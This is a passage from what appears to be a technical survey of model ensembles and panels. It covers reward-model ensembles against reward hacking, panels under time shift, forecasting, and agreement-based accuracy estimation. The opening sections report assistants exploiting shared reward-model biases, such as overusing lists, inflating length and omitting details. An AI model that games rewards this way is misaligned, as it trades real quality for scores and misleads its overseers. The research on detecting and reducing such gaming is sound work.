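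*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of ensembles against reward hacking. It pretrained the same network five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each on human preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they often disagreed once a language model had optimized its output for reward, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

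The researchers then used reward models to choose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Summaries chosen by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining gave more than twice the gain of separate fine-tuning, which fits the rule that averaging can cancel only the effects of random choices made anew for each member. The models were small by current standards, at 3 billion parameters, and the judge was trained on the same preference data. The ensembles also beat single reward models when PaLM 2 was the judge.

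Even separately pretrained members of an ensemble shared some mistakes. They overrated replies formatted as lists, and after an assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its replies contained a list, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances for error. All the members rewarded these changes, so measuring disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

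Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why such errors survive. In the ideal solution to the usual training problem, a reply's new probability is proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(reward/λ)

where λ is a penalty for moving away from the original model. They prove that averaging more reward models from the same training process brings the result closer to what their long-run average reward would produce. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of reward models. If that average is biased, the ensemble converges on the biased result.

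Because of the exponential, errors that all the reward models share distort training much more than errors only one makes. Suppose λ is 0.2, and five reward models all overrate one kind of reply by 1 point. Training then multiplies the odds of that reply over an equally good, correctly scored one by e⁵, or about 148. If only one of the five makes this mistake, the average is too high by 0.2 and the multiplier is e, about 2.7. The result from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who didn't run experiments on ensembles, agrees with what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

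A model trained or selected to score well with a panel of judging agents may get high scores only by learning the panel's weaknesses. A builder should therefore test the panel on replies produced after that training or selection, and have people grade a sample of them.

### The passage of time

Both the questions and the right answers can change over time. Cetinkaya and colleagues tested their eight models on sorting HuffPost headlines into nine news categories. They learned the panel's weights on articles from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on articles from 2016 to 2018. The weighted panel scored 78.8% and the best single model 78.2%. In its worst year, the panel scored 77.2%. The models came out years after the articles, so their training data may well cover the later news. The test therefore shows that the weights still worked on later articles, but it is little evidence of how a panel would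 perform if its models had not been trained on news from that period.

Forecasting is a stricter test, because the outcome isn't in any model's training data. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), had twelve language models answer 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament with 925 human participants. The models' combined forecasts beat a constant forecast of 50%, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the human crowd's. But with only 31 questions, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The models also leaned towards yes, although the outcomes were split almost evenly between yes and no.

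Results from 2026 are less encouraging about combining answers. The three models that predicted stock movements in *Unanimously Bullish* made almost identical errors, and the voting rules that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used to predict future events had accuracy close to chance. Newer models may forecast much better individually, but that wouldn't show that a panel of them beats its best member.

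A forecasting panel's drop in accuracy under shift is harder to measure than its accuracy. Comparing events from before and after the models' training cutoff can overstate the drop, because the agents may remember the earlier outcomes. It is better to ask a new batch of questions every month after the cutoff and record the answers before the outcomes are known. Some batches will be harder than others, so a single model, and ideally a human crowd, should answer the same questions for comparison. Running the agents with and without a search tool would show whether they are failing for lack of recent information, which more votes can't supply.

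### Tests that are still missing

None of these experiments compared a panel of different current models with a single model on an equal budget, using both ordinary and shifted versions of the same open-ended questions. The test with matched clean and noisy questions used samples from one model. The tests with different models used either a fixed list of answers or only nine substances, and the reward models scored text instead of answering questions.

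The noisy mathematics problems would be a good first test, because different models may split a misspelled word into different tokens and so misread different words. A mixed panel could then close some of the gap that remained after repeated sampling. One could draw five samples from each of three models and compare their combined vote with that of 15 samples from the best of the three, on both clean and misspelled problems. If the mixed panel led by more on the misspelled problems than on the clean ones, mixing models would have helped with the noise itself.

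There is also little direct evidence on how panels perform when the right answers change. A test could ask a panel about rules before and after an amendment, and vary how many agents can look up the new version. Four agents using the old rule might outvote one that has the current rule. Discussion might correct the majority, or it might lead the informed agent to change its answer.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

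Shifted questions often have no answer key at first. A builder can still measure how often two models give the same answer, and can sometimes use that rate to estimate how often they are right.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 shifts, mostly in image classification. On many shifts, the networks' accuracies lie close to the kind of line used to measure effective robustness, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The researchers found that agreement between pairs of networks then follows almost the same line:

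Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for hidden scores. Agreement needs no answer key, so a builder can find a and b from the pairs and apply them to accuracy:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on graded ordinary questions.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on ordinary and on shifted questions.
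3. Fit a line to the transformed agreement rates.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each model's ordinary accuracy into an estimate for the shifted questions.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ordinary questions and 80% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% of ordinary questions and 66% of shifted ones. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.98 and an intercept of about −0.41. A model that is right on 85% of ordinary questions should be right on about 73% of shifted ones. A real estimate needs more than two pairs, because a line fits any two points exactly. The same line could also predict a panel's accuracy, since Abe and colleagues found that ensembles of image classifiers follow the same trend as single networks.

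Where the pattern held, the average error of these estimates was at most 2 percentage points. It didn't hold on images of tissue from different hospitals, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Scatter in the agreement rates is a useful warning of this problem because agreement can be measured without grading any answers.

Shared errors can make the method's estimates wrong without any such warning. If only the savings limit changes, the models will agree just as often as before. The line then has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and every point lies on it. A model that was right 85% of the time before the change still gets an estimate of 85%, even if its true accuracy has fallen to 60%.

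A similar failure can occur when models rely on a misleading clue, such as the background of a picture. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that estimates based on agreement would then "systematically overestimate" performance. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also concludes that the pattern doesn't hold under every kind of shift.

The estimates also depend on how the models differ from one another. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on lightly fine-tuned models. Versions of one model trained on the same examples in different orders, or on different subsets of them, agreed too often on shifted data, which made the estimates too optimistic. Starting each version's final layer from different random values worked much better. On reading-comprehension questions about Reddit posts, the estimates'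 average relative error was 3.5% with different starting values, 9.6% with different orders and 13.9% with different subsets.

Combining different pretrained models also worked on language tasks, but the models were older ones, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, and most of the tests involved fine-tuning. The method is promising for a panel of current models that only receive prompts, but it needs checking there. Repeated samples from one model probably suit it poorly, because they share all of that model's misconceptions.

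Grading even 100 randomly chosen shifted questions is a good safeguard against a wrong accuracy estimate. If the true accuracy is 60%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, which is small enough to show that an estimate of 85% is too high.
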